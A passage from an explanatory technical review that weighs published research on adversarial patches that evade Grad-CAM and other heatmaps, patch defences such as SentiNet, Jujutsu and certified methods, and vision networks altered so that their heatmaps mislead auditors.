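| ResNet-34, chosen class | 100.0% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
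| DenseNet-121, chosen class | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The VGG19 results cover all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and the other two rows cover 5,000 of them, with the patch in the top-right corner. On average, the hidden patches received no more than 8.2% of the heatmap, the share an even spread would give them. This conflicts with the earlier finding from SentiNet, a patch detector built on Grad-CAM, that patches cannot easily avoid being highlighted.

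Hiding the patch from Grad-CAM makes the attack less likely to produce the attacker's chosen class, but barely reduces its chance of causing a misclassification. On VGG19, about 19% of the images were assigned a wrong class other than the chosen one, and about 3% kept their original label.

The averages don't show how often the patch was well hidden. An average of 8.2% could come from many heatmaps with a blank corner and a few with a bright one. Subramanya and colleagues show one failure in which the patch remains partly visible.

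### Avoiding a cold spot

Very low heatmap intensity over the patch could also reveal it. The energy ratio of 2.61% is about a third of what an even map would give, so a reviewer might learn to look for an unusually blue square. Subramanya and colleagues therefore tried a different penalty, which pushes the heatmap's intensity towards the top-right corner while the patch sits in the top-left.

With the new patches, the classifier predicted the target class in 83.5% of cases. The patch's share of the heatmap was 14.99%, down from 76.96% for an ordinary patch, and the top-right corner's share rose from 1.65% to 7.57%. Most of that rise follows from the drop in the patch's share. The corner's share of the intensity outside the patch rose only from 7.2% to 8.9%, which is what it would be if that intensity were spread evenly.

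The patch is still about 1.8 times as bright on the map as an average region of the same size. But ordinary objects produce far stronger contrasts, so a reviewer would have little reason to suspect the corner.

### Supervised attention and universal patches

Training a network to produce good heatmaps did not prevent the attack in a test on GAIN, a network based on VGG19. GAIN was trained on images in which people had outlined the objects, and the training pushed its Grad-CAM map onto those outlines. Subramanya and colleagues attacked it on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, and used the class to which the network gave the lowest probability as the target. Ordinary patches succeeded in 94.34% of cases, with an energy ratio of 37.90%. Hidden patches succeeded in 94.70%, with a ratio of 3.2%, so hiding the patch did not lower the success rate here.

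They then made one universal patch for each of the 20 classes, learned on training images and tested on new ones. Averaged over the classes, the ordinary patches had a success rate of 98.8% and an energy ratio of 69.6%, and the hidden ones 93.6% and 0.9%. The averages conceal large differences between classes:

| Target class | Ordinary patch: success | Ordinary patch: energy ratio | Hidden patch: success | Hidden patch: energy ratio |
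|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 100% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Cow | 100% | 94.4% | 34.3% | 2.4% |
| Table | 99.0% | 78.2% | 87.3% | 3.7% |
| Boat | 98.8% | 47.7% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 99.9% | 16.9% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Plant | 98.7% | 1.1% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Bus | 92.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

The cow patch became much less effective when it was designed to stay out of the heatmap, while the TV patch went from taking up nearly the whole heatmap to none of it and remained almost as effective. The last two rows are the most surprising, because the ordinary patches for "plant" and "bus" were missing from the heatmap even though nobody had tried to hide them. Grad-CAM can therefore fail to highlight a patch even when the attack doesn't target the heatmap.

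### Where the evidence sits and which pixels put it there

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the true cause of a prediction. Whether that is a fault depends on what the map is supposed to show, because a bright cell's activation can come from pixels well outside the block it colours.

Suppose the patch covers the bottom-right quarter of an image in the two-map example, and an added "soccer ball" map has a weight of 40. If each cell responds only to its own quarter, the patch can raise only the bottom-right cell, and the heatmap must highlight it. Now let every cell respond to the whole image. The patch can then produce

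$$A^3=\begin{bmatrix}4.8&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad L^{\mathrm{ball}}=10\,A^3=\begin{bmatrix}48&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The ball logit is 48, all of it from the top-left cell, and the energy ratio of the patch is 0. The map correctly shows where the evidence is in the last layer. But if we covered the patch with a grey square, the top-left cell would no longer activate and the ball logit would drop to 0.

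Real networks have the large receptive fields that this requires. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In ResNet-50, each cell of the last layer has a receptive field of 483×483 pixels, larger than the whole 224×224 photograph (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, *PatchGuard*, 2020). In vision transformers, the features in every layer can draw on the entire image (*PatchCURE*, 2023).

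Xiang and colleagues also measured how far a patch's influence spreads. They applied the final linear layer of ResNet-50 to each cell separately to get a prediction for each, and attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels. The share of cells with a wrong prediction rose from 59.9% to 84.4%. On a 7×7 grid, that is 12 more cells, but a square patch of this size can overlap at most nine. On ImageNette, an easier dataset with ten classes, the share rose by 41.1 percentage points, or about 20 cells.

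This spread is limited. Xiang and colleagues note that a cell responds far more strongly to the centre of its receptive field than to the edges, so a patch has little effect on distant cells. That may be why Grad-CAM usually highlights the location of an ordinary patch, and why hiding the patch takes extra optimisation.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) give more direct evidence in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They placed universal patches in the top-left corner of images to stop YOLOv2, an object detector, from finding a chosen kind of object elsewhere in the image. The patches covered less than 6% of the image and never overlapped the objects. Mean average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100, fell from 76.85 to 56.24. In a related test, plain white patches and random noise did not lower the score.

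They then shrank the filters in the later layers to a single cell, which stops those layers from combining information from different places. New patches made against this version had no effect: the detector scored 59.55 before the attack and 59.57 after it. The change also made the detector much worse on clean images, so it isn't a practical defence, but the result shows that the earlier patches relied on information spreading between locations.

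### Testing the inference on each network

The defence of Grad-CAM is correct for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Both are pooled networks, so Draelos and Carin's proof applies and the map shows exactly what each cell contributed to the logit. An energy ratio of 5.3% on DenseNet-121 therefore means that the cells over the patch held only about 5% of the positive evidence for the wrong class. The attack had moved the evidence to cells outside the patch, and the map showed it there correctly.

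VGG19, the network used in the largest experiment, has several fully connected layers, so the map can also be wrong about the last layer. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated this without an attack in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet with the weights connecting the lower nine rows of its 14×14 final maps to the next layer fixed at zero. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect the prediction.

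They tested the network on 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. They scored each heatmap by dividing its Euclidean norm (the square root of its summed squares) in the unseen part by its norm over the whole image. A score of 0 would be correct, and an even map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM averaged about 22%, because it applies a single weight to every cell of a feature map, including cells that the later layers ignore. HiResCAM, which uses a separate slope for each cell, scored 0.

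If Grad-CAM can highlight cells that have no influence, it could also underrate highly influential ones. The attack on VGG19 may therefore have hidden patches partly by exploiting the averaged weights. Saha and colleagues criticise the same averaging and replace it with the formula that HiResCAM uses. Running HiResCAM on the hidden patches for VGG19 would help show how much of the effect comes from averaging, but Subramanya and colleagues did not compare any such variant.

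HiResCAM would not solve the whole problem. In the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% had no effect on the prediction. The strip in between, more than a third of the image, can influence the prediction through cells higher up, but the map can never highlight it. HiResCAM would therefore miss any patch in that strip that changed the label, even though its map would show the cells' contributions correctly.

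### Patches that need help, and patches that suppress

The argument from a known cause has its own weakness. Changing the patch changes the label, but the rest of the image may still be needed to produce it. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) found that this dependence can be strong for patches that cover 2% of an image and are optimised for a single photograph and location. These patches could take values outside the normal range of pixels. Moving one by a single pixel restored the original label. The attack also failed when the patch was moved to another photograph, unless a border of the surrounding image was moved with it.

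Subramanya and colleagues also made each of their main patches for a single photograph, so the wrong label may depend on the patch and the scene together. In that case, a map that highlights part of the scene is not entirely wrong. Their universal patches are better evidence because they worked on new photographs, so they cannot have depended on the details of any one scene.

A patch can also change the prediction by lowering the logits of other classes. Suppose a network with two classes gives "dog" a logit of 10 and "ball" a logit of 3, which comes from a round shape in the background. A patch that lowers "dog" to 1 and leaves "ball" at 3 makes the network predict "ball". The heatmap for "ball" correctly highlights the round shape. The patch appears only as negative cells in the map for "dog", and Grad-CAM's ReLU removes those. The loss used by Subramanya and colleagues also rewards this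 kind of patch, because lowering the other logits raises the target's probability. We can't tell from their results how often their patches worked this way.

Even so, the heatmap is not a reliable way to find patches, because it can describe the last layer correctly and still highlight the wrong part of the image. An occlusion map comes closer to showing which pixels to distrust. On GAIN, it still put nearly a third of its intensity on the hidden patches.

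### Other patches that escape heatmaps

Before this attack, Karmon and colleagues had reported that patches often did not show up in another kind of map. They changed the pixels of patched images step by step until the network stopped giving the wrong answer, and recorded where the largest changes fell. Across 2,800 images, the square with the most change overlapped the patch 0.13% to 5.4% of the time, depending on the type of patch and the measure. A randomly placed square would overlap it about 2.7% of the time.

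This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the changes show the easiest way to correct the network's answer, which may be to strengthen the original object instead of removing the patch. Karmon and colleagues observed this themselves in a picture of a sports car that the network labelled "iPod", where the changes emphasised the car and barely altered the patch.

In *We Can Always Catch You*, Liang, Li and Huang (2021) used patches that hide people from YOLO, and the Grad-CAM map for "person" was usually brightest on the patch. YOLO multiplies the class probability by a separate confidence that any object is present, and the patches attack that confidence. The map explains only the class probability, so it can highlight the patch while wrongly suggesting that the patch supports the detection.

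A filter that greyed out the 15% of image pixels that were brightest in the Grad-CAM heatmap let the detector find 46 of 50 people hidden by adversarial patches. Liang and colleagues then adjusted the patches to lower their Grad-CAM scores by about 70%. They changed a pixel only if the change would also help to hide the person, or if its effect on the heatmap was at least three times its effect on the detector's confidence. Of the 50 adjusted patches, 28 got past the filter.

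In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) made patches that are hard to see in the photograph itself. Their attack places an 84×84 patch where the predicted class is easy to change and the texture is busy, then favours changes that people barely notice. It made each of four networks classify at least 99% of ImageNet photographs as its target class, "toaster". In a test, 28 people picked out the altered image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a patch made with PGD.

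The loss contains no penalty on the heatmap, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in 53.7% of cases on ResNet-50 and 81.3% on Swin-Base, a vision transformer. The patch covers 14% of the image, so a random point would fall outside it 86% of the time. On ResNet-50, the brightest point therefore fell on the patch far more often than it would by chance. Placement may partly explain this, since the attack uses Grad-CAM to choose a spot that mattered for the original class. Dutta and Zhang also don't specify which class's map they checked, and a map for the original class would be little evidence of what caused the answer "toaster".

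Newer defences have not closed this gap. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) describes a defence that uses an explanation method to extract patterns, called "concepts", from the network's activations, then covers the image regions behind the most influential ones. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the defence could design a patch to manipulate these concepts, but leaves testing this to future work.

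## SentiNet and other defences that use heatmaps to find patches

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino's *SentiNet* uses Grad-CAM only to pick out suspect regions. Every heatmap has a brightest region, so a detector that treated this region as a patch would flag every photograph. *SentiNet* therefore pastes each suspect region onto other photographs and checks whether the classifier gives them the same label as the original. A universal patch should cause this almost every time, while a dog's head pasted onto a picture of a car usually won't.

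### How SentiNet works

Suppose a network labels a photograph "toaster". SentiNet then takes six steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the photograph into pieces along its edges and patterns. The network classifies each piece, and SentiNet keeps the two most confident classes other than "toaster".
2. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap for "toaster" and one for each of these two classes. SentiNet turns each heatmap into a mask that contains every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum.
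3. SentiNet subtracts each of the other masks from the toaster mask, which removes regions that support several classes. It also keeps the original toaster mask, so there are up to three suspect regions.
4. It cuts each suspect region out of the photograph, pastes it onto 100 clean test images, and counts how many of them the network now labels "toaster".
5. It fills the same mask with an inert pattern, such as random noise, pastes that onto the test images, and records the network's average confidence.
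6. It compares the two numbers with those from clean images and raises an alarm if the combination is unusual.

The inert pattern helps SentiNet distinguish a patch from a large ordinary object. Suppose a small patch makes the network classify 95 of the 100 test images as "toaster". Noise of the same size hides little of each image, so the network's average confidence stays high, at 0.8. A real toaster that fills most of its photograph might also change 95 classifications to "toaster", but noise of that size covers the objects underneath, and average confidence drops to 0.2. SentiNet should flag only the patch. It sets the boundary by fitting a curve along the upper edge of the results for clean images and adding a small margin, so it needs no examples of attacks.

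SentiNet therefore uses the heatmap only to pick out candidate regions, and uses the pasting test to determine whether to raise an alarm. A mask that includes some of the dog as well as the patch may do little harm, but if the mask misses the patch, the pasting test cannot detect it.

### Detection rates

Chou and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. Besides adversarial patches, they used a "trojan trigger", a small square that makes an altered face recognition network report one particular person, and a backdoor that makes a road-sign detector mistake a stop sign with a yellow flower on it for a warning sign. They calculated detection rates only for the images that fooled the network.

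| Network and attack | Images that fooled the network | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, faces, trojan trigger | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, road signs, backdoor | 134 of 145 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet, one patch | 338 of 400 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet, two patches | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, video of a printed patch | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

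Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result for road signs to the heatmap. The layer that Grad-CAM used in that network has only 12×12 cells, compared with 16×16 in the face network, and the coarser masks probably included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower.

The evidence on patches is narrower than the number of images suggests, because the ImageNet tests all used the same patch, the "toaster" from Brown and colleagues, enlarged to cover about a quarter of each image. If the pasting test works for that patch in one photograph, it will probably work in most others. The video also shows only one banana and one printed patch. Chou and colleagues point out that a majority vote over ten frames would have classified the whole clean video correctly and rejected the whole attacked one.

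SentiNet did worse when the developers of a rival defence retested it in *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023). With patches covering 5% to 7% of each ImageNet photograph, it caught 73.04% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7.66% of clean images. Chen and colleagues say it missed attacks because subtracting the other classes' masks sometimes removes the patch itself. But SentiNet's published algorithm also tests the unsubtracted mask, so this can't be the whole explanation unless their version left that mask out. Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the random placement of the pasted region, which can cover the main object in a test image.

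### Attacks aimed at SentiNet

Chou and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows exactly how SentiNet works. The noise they added across a whole image could copy the heatmap of an image with a patch, but SentiNet is only meant to stop attackers who control a small region of the image.

Chou and colleagues then confined the noise to one region of the image. Noise in the bottom-right, where the patch had been, could still reproduce the chosen heatmap. When the noise was in the top-left corner, it could not produce a bright spot in the bottom-right, and the heatmap lit up near the noise instead. They conclude that localised noise can affect only the corresponding part of the map.

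This is a broad conclusion to draw from one illustrated example, and the test's goal was especially hard. VGG-16's architecture implies that each cell in the last convolutional layer takes its input from 196×196 pixels. On a 224×224 image, a small patch in the top-left corner therefore can't change the activations in the bottom-right corner. It could only brighten the heatmap there by changing the channel weights that Grad-CAM applies to the existing activations. Hiding a patch is easier, because an attacker only has to move the evidence to cells just outside it.

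The third test came closer to that goal. For each of several settings, Chou and colleagues made 40 universal patches, using a loss designed to cause a chosen wrong class and minimise the Grad-CAM output. They applied each patch to 100 ImageNet photographs, which gave 4,000 attacked images per setting. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the Grad-CAM region was below 0.5. When they gave more weight to hiding the patch, it fooled the network less often. At the best setting, the patch caused the chosen class and stayed hidden in about 10% of the images.

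For most other parts of SentiNet, Chou and colleagues argue that an attack would be difficult but do not build one. For example, an attacker might design a patch in which one part triggers a second class, so that the subtraction step removes that part from the mask. Chou and colleagues think such a patch would be very hard to make and leave the question to others. An attacker who controls the training could also teach the network to treat the inert pattern as the target class, but the defender can choose a new pattern afterwards.

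In the SentiNet paper's own results, a partly transparent patch covering more than about 35% of the image evaded detection by falling below the alarm boundary, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. The paper treats this as a limit of any such method, since a large enough picture of a real toaster would also determine the prediction.

### Why hidden patches did better elsewhere

The hidden patches of Subramanya and colleagues succeeded far more often than 10% of the time. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

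| | SentiNet's test | Hidden patches, one per photograph | Hidden patches, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 | VGG19 | GAIN, based on VGG19 |
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Patch size | about 25% of the image in the detection tests | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Position | random in the detection tests | fixed corner | fixed corner |
| Measure of hiding | overlap below 0.5 | share of heatmap intensity | share of heatmap intensity |
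| Result | about 10% fooled the network and were hidden | 77.9% reached the target class; average share 6.8% | 93.6% reached the target class; average share 0.9% |

The last row mixes two kinds of figure because Subramanya and colleagues report success and hiding separately. For the universal patches, the averages still give a minimum for how often a patch both succeeded and stayed hidden. The patch received 0.9% of the heatmap on average, so it can have received an even share (8.2%) or more in at most 11% of images. Since 93.6% of images were classified as the target class, at least 82% must have been classified that way while the patch received less than an even share. The averages for the single-photograph patches on VGG19 are too high to give a useful minimum.

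A patch made for one photograph is easier to optimise than a universal one, and this could explain part of the gap. It can't explain the results for the universal patches, which, like SentiNet's, were tested on new photographs. Those results might depend on the number of classes, because a patch has fewer competing classes when there are only 20. But the single-photograph patches also succeeded often with 1,000 classes, so having many classes doesn't by itself prevent a patch from being hidden.

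The hidden patches probably benefited from their fixed corner position, because the optimiser had to keep only one block of heatmap cells dark. A patch that may appear anywhere has to stay hidden wherever it lands. Position also affects ordinary patches. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested ten existing patches at every second pixel position on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found stable hot-spots where networks were more vulnerable. Success in one corner is therefore weak evidence of success at random positions.

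A larger patch could help or hinder the attacker. It controls more of the input, so it should fool the network more easily. But it also covers more of the heatmap, which leaves the attacker fewer cells outside the patch in which to put the evidence. On VGG's 14×14 map, a patch covering a quarter of the image lies over about 49 cells, compared with 16 for a patch covering 8.2%.

The patch's share of the heatmap also measures hiding differently from SentiNet's threshold, which is 15% of the heatmap's peak. On a flat heatmap, the patch's share would be only 8.2%, which looks well hidden, but SentiNet would put the entire image in the mask. The universal patches' average brightness is below the threshold, though individual pixels or images may exceed it. Their share is 0.9% over 8.2% of the image, so they are about 11% as bright as the map's average, and their average brightness can't exceed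 about 11% of the peak.

The loss functions may account for much of the disagreement. Subramanya and colleagues penalised the share of the heatmap inside the patch, which lets the total grow, while Chou and colleagues describe minimising the Grad-CAM output itself. In a pooled network, the logit fixes the map's total before the ReLU, so lowering the whole map directly weakens the evidence for the attacker's class. VGG-16 has more layers at the end, but a similar conflict is likely. If the penalty in SentiNet's test covered the whole map, it partly counteracted the attack.

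Neither paper tested the hidden patches against the complete SentiNet pipeline, and the retest by Chen and colleagues used ordinary patches. Testing the universal patches would be more informative, because patches made for one photograph could escape detection even if Grad-CAM highlights them perfectly. They may not fool the classifier when SentiNet pastes them onto other images. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such patches may challenge their method.

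### Jujutsu

Jujutsu, by Chen and colleagues, keeps SentiNet's basic design but changes both stages. It makes its heatmap with SmoothGrad instead of Grad-CAM and blurs it, so that one stray bright pixel can't determine the result. It draws a box covering about 20% of the image around the brightest point, then pastes the contents onto two clean images where their heatmaps are darkest, to avoid covering the main object. If the classifier gives both images the same label as the original, Jujutsu treats the region as a patch.

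Jujutsu then blanks out the suspect region, and a generative network fills it in using the rest of the picture. If the repaired image gets the same label as before, Jujutsu withdraws the alarm, because removing a real patch should have changed the label. On ImageNet, the full system caught 96.89% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.74% of clean images. After the repair, the classifier gave the correct label for 77.47% of the attacked images.

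Chen and colleagues then tried to hide universal patches from the SmoothGrad map. They added a penalty on the map's intensity inside the patch and used softplus to obtain useful gradients, as earlier attacks on gradient maps had done. The average success rate over four datasets fell from 99% to 4.9%. They conclude that a patch can't become less prominent on the map without losing its influence on the prediction.

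This is the closest published counterpart to SentiNet's 10%, and it supports the view that universal patches are hard to hide. But one patch took about 18 days to compute, so Chen and colleagues trained the hidden patches on 200 images, compared with 2,000 for ordinary patches, and used a cruder version of the heatmap. They did not train ordinary patches on the same reduced budget, so the penalty may not have caused the entire drop.

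A more successful attack used patches that Chen and colleagues optimised to keep working with half their pixels missing. Jujutsu's repair stage can blank out a random part of the suspect region instead of all of it, which reduces false alarms. When it blanked out half the region, these patches succeeded on between 28% and about 60% of images, depending on the dataset. Blanking out the whole region reduced their average success rate to 22%.

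When Dutta and Zhang tested Jujutsu against their hard-to-see patches, each made for a single image, 99.8% still produced the target class. This may have little to do with the heatmap, since ordinary PGD confined to a patch, with no attempt to deceive a heatmap, also succeeded 95.1% of the time. The universal patch of Brown and colleagues never succeeded. The weakness is probably in the pasting test, because a perturbation that depends on one photograph may have no effect on another.

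### Removing the suspect region without testing it

Some defences skip the pasting test and erase whatever the heatmap highlights. Hayes proposed one in 2018 called "digital watermarking". It computes how strongly each pixel affects the loss, then masks unusually dense clusters of high values. Hayes reported 63% accuracy under attack by 42×42-pixel patches, with a 12% drop in accuracy on clean images.

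Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, obtained a similar result with an attacker who ignored the defence. They then let the attacker take it into account. The masking step has no useful gradient, so their attack ran the defence normally when computing the prediction but treated it as if it had left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This approximation was enough to defeat it:

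| Patch size in pixels | Accuracy, attacker ignores the defence | Accuracy, attacker accounts for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 42×42 | 56% | 13% |
| 52×52 | 49% | 8% |
| 60×60 | 45% | 5% |

The attacker could only place patches in the corners, so a less restricted attack might lower these figures further. The same paper also reports an attack that broke a defence that smooths abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so the problem isn't limited to heatmaps. Attackers can optimise against any processing step if they can approximate its effect.

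The Grad-CAM filter of Liang and colleagues is a similar defence for object detectors. It greys out the 15% of *pixels* where the heatmap is brightest, whereas SentiNet's mask keeps everything above 15% of the heatmap's maximum *brightness*. The filter takes only about 85 milliseconds, but the percentage needs tuning. In one example, the detector missed the person when the filter removed less than 10% or more than 30% of the pixels. Liang and colleagues call the bright spot on a patch a "signature". They removed it from their own adjusted patches and warn that attackers can do the same.

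Liang and colleagues therefore built a second detector that needs no heatmap. It starts with a small part of the image where a person seems likely and gradually adds neighbouring blocks. In an ordinary picture, a person detected in a small region should still be detected in a larger one. If the person is no longer detected as the region grows, the added blocks probably contain a patch. This check caught 48 of 50 original patches and 47 of 50 patches adjusted to evade the Grad-CAM filter, with no false alarms on 100 clean images. It takes about 1.5 seconds per image. They did not try to design patches to evade the new check.

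### Covering every position

A defender who doesn't know where the patch is can also cover every possible place in turn. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) slide a grey square across the image, much as Zeiler and Fergus did to study what networks respond to, but they use the predictions to detect attacks without making a heatmap.

For a patch of up to 5×5 pixels, the square measures 7×7 and moves one pixel at a time. Wherever the patch is, the square covers it completely at a 3×3 block of positions, and the attacker can't influence those nine predictions. In the simplest version, each 3×3 block counts as one vote if all nine of its predictions agree, and the defence raises an alarm if the votes are for more than one class. If a patch makes a network label a cat "truck", most blocks may count as votes for "truck", but the block that covers the patch should count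 as a vote for "cat", which triggers the alarm. The full version compares average confidence with a threshold instead of requiring all nine predictions to agree.

This design makes it possible to prove a guarantee for individual images. If every block votes for "cat" on the clean image, no patch of the permitted size can change all of those votes. The defence will therefore either output "cat" or raise an alarm, whatever pixels the attacker chooses. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that are correctly classified and have this guarantee, so even an attacker who knows about the defence can't lower it.

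Chiang and colleagues had earlier given the first certified defence against patches, using interval arithmetic. For each possible patch position, the pixels under the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, and the others stay fixed. The method then calculates the lowest and highest values each later unit could reach. For example, if a unit has weights of 2 and −1, with the first pixel under the patch and the second fixed at 0.5, its output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. After ReLU, the range is 0 to 1.5. If the correct class has the highest logit in the worst case for every position, no patch can change the answer.

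The table compares the two defences on CIFAR-10 with patches of 5×5 pixels. The three rows for Minority Reports use different voting thresholds.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, Chiang and colleagues | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Minority Reports | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Minority Reports | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| Minority Reports | 92.4% | 43.8% |

Interval arithmetic gives the stronger guarantee. It certifies that the network still gives the right answer, whereas Minority Reports may raise an alarm instead, so an attacker could still stop a system from working by setting off alarms. Minority Reports also depends on knowing the patch's maximum size and shape in advance, and it was extremely ineffective when McCoyd and colleagues left out training on partly covered images. It requires 676 predictions for a 32×32-pixel image, and larger images need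 bigger steps to keep the computation manageable.

Other certified defences limit how far the patch's influence can spread. PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, uses networks with small receptive fields, so a patch can affect only the cells near it. This stops a hidden patch from putting its evidence elsewhere on the map. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes an extension, PatchGuard++, that masks the feature maps in every possible position and checks whether the resulting predictions disagree. The small receptive fields reduce accuracy, though. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues on ImageNet, PatchGuard had a provable accuracy under attack of only 11.7% and a false-positive rate of 44.67%. Jujutsu's 77.47% is much higher, but it was measured against particular attacks, whereas PatchGuard's figure holds for every patch of the permitted size.

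### Heatmaps in defences from 2025

Some new patch defences still use explanation methods. The defence in *Concept-Based Masking* maps the two most influential concepts back onto the image and blurs the strongest 5% of pixels in each map. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size.

The experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNette, with patches covering 1% to 3% of the image. The defence recovered the right answer for 94.4% to 96.0% of the images that had fooled the undefended network. PatchCleanser, a certified defence that covers parts of the image in turn, recovered 90.3% to 92.2%. The defence was also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 97.9% compared with 96.9%.

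The comparison probably favours the new method, because the researchers reduced PatchCleanser's number of masks from six to three and seem to have chosen their own settings using the results they report. Those settings matter a great deal, since blurring 1% of pixels instead of 5% lowered recovery to between 52.1% and 61.8%. PatchCleanser can also give guarantees, while the new defence has not yet been tested against an adaptive attack. Such a test is important because Hayes's defence also looked effective until Chiang and colleagues attacked it directly.

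Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, prefer to train the network to resist patches. They argue that certified defences are too slow for real-time object detection, and so are methods that detect and remove patches, including those that use heatmaps. They developed a faster way to make varied patches for training, which produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, compared with 49 hours for a single patch using the usual method.

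A network trained in this way needs no heatmap when it runs, but the training has drawbacks. When Chen and colleagues tried it on ImageNette, going from one target class to five lowered accuracy under attack from 92.29% to 78.97% and raised the false-positive rate from 20.23% to 27.05%. Jujutsu's accuracy stayed above 94% in both cases, with false positives below 1%.

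## Models altered to give misleading heatmaps

A network's supplier can change the network instead of the images, for example to hide a bias. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this with an income classifier that relied on race and sex. The altered classifier was about as accurate as before, but its LRP map no longer gave any importance to race or sex.

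An alteration like this affects every input an auditor tries, and the auditor usually has no copy of the original network for comparison.

### Adding the same weights to every class

The simplest alteration exploits the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+t}}{\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}+t}}=\frac{e^t\,e^{S_c}}{e^t\sum_{c'}e^{S_{c'}}}=P_c$$

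In a pooled network, someone can do this by editing the last layer. Choose a number $v_k$ for each feature map and add it to that map's weight in *every* class. Each logit then rises by $t=\sum_k v_k\overline{A^k}$, where $\overline{A^k}$ is the mean of map $k$. This amount varies from image to image, but for any one image it is the same for all classes. The Grad-CAM map of every class, before the ReLU, changes by

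$$\Delta L_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k v_k A^k_{ij}$$

In the two-map example, "dog" has weights of 1 and 2, and suppose a single rival class has weights of 0 and 0. The logits are 2 and 0, so the probability of "dog" is 88%. Now add −2 to both classes' weights for the first map and 6 to both classes' weights for the second. The weights become −1 and 8 for "dog", and −2 and 6 for the rival:

$$S_{\mathrm{dog}}=-1\times1+8\times0.5=3,\qquad S_{\mathrm{rival}}=-2\times1+6\times0.5=1$$

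"Dog" still leads by 2, so its probability is still 88%. But its heatmap is now

$$L=-0.25\,A^1+2\,A^2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}$$

The top-left cell's share has dropped from 75% to 33%, and the peak is in the opposite corner.

When an attacker perturbs an image, the new heatmap may be correct, because the network may really be relying on a different part of the image. That can't explain the altered network's heatmap, since the two networks give the same probabilities for every possible image, including partly covered ones. In both, covering the top-left quarter lowers the probability of "dog" to 62%, while covering the bottom-right lowers it only to 82%. The top-left matters more, but the altered map suggests the opposite. The map still shows what each cell adds to the logit, but the logit now includes an amount that has no effect on the probabilities.

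Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. Since any function can be added, the gradient of a single logit with respect to the image can take any form. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that two ordinary training runs, with no attacker involved, could produce networks with the same predictions but different gradients.

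Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG19 model to make its Grad-CAM heatmaps misleading. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer and added 10 times that sum to every logit. In their examples, the highlighted areas for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the top-left corner. Further training would not remove the alteration, because adding the same amount to every logit has no effect on the loss.

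Their version needs an extra connection, which an inspector could find. Editing only the existing weights is harder to notice but gives less control, because the new heatmap has to be a weighted sum of feature maps the network already produces.

### Drawing a chosen heatmap

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, got around this limit by adding a feature map that contains the picture they wanted. Suppose we give the small network a third map that always has 100 in the top-right cell and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of 40 for "dog". Its mean is 25, so it adds 1,000 to the logit. We then subtract 1,000 from the bias for "dog". The logit is 2 again, but the heatmap is

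$$L=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&1000\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

After normalisation, only the top-right cell is visible. The cells of the map add up to the logit minus the bias, so a large negative bias allows a large false highlight.

Viering and colleagues built four versions of VGG-16 that give misleading heatmaps. For every image, the first version produced a flat heatmap and the second produced a smiley face. Accuracy on ImageNet was 71.592% before the change and 71.594% after it, a difference they traced to rounding.

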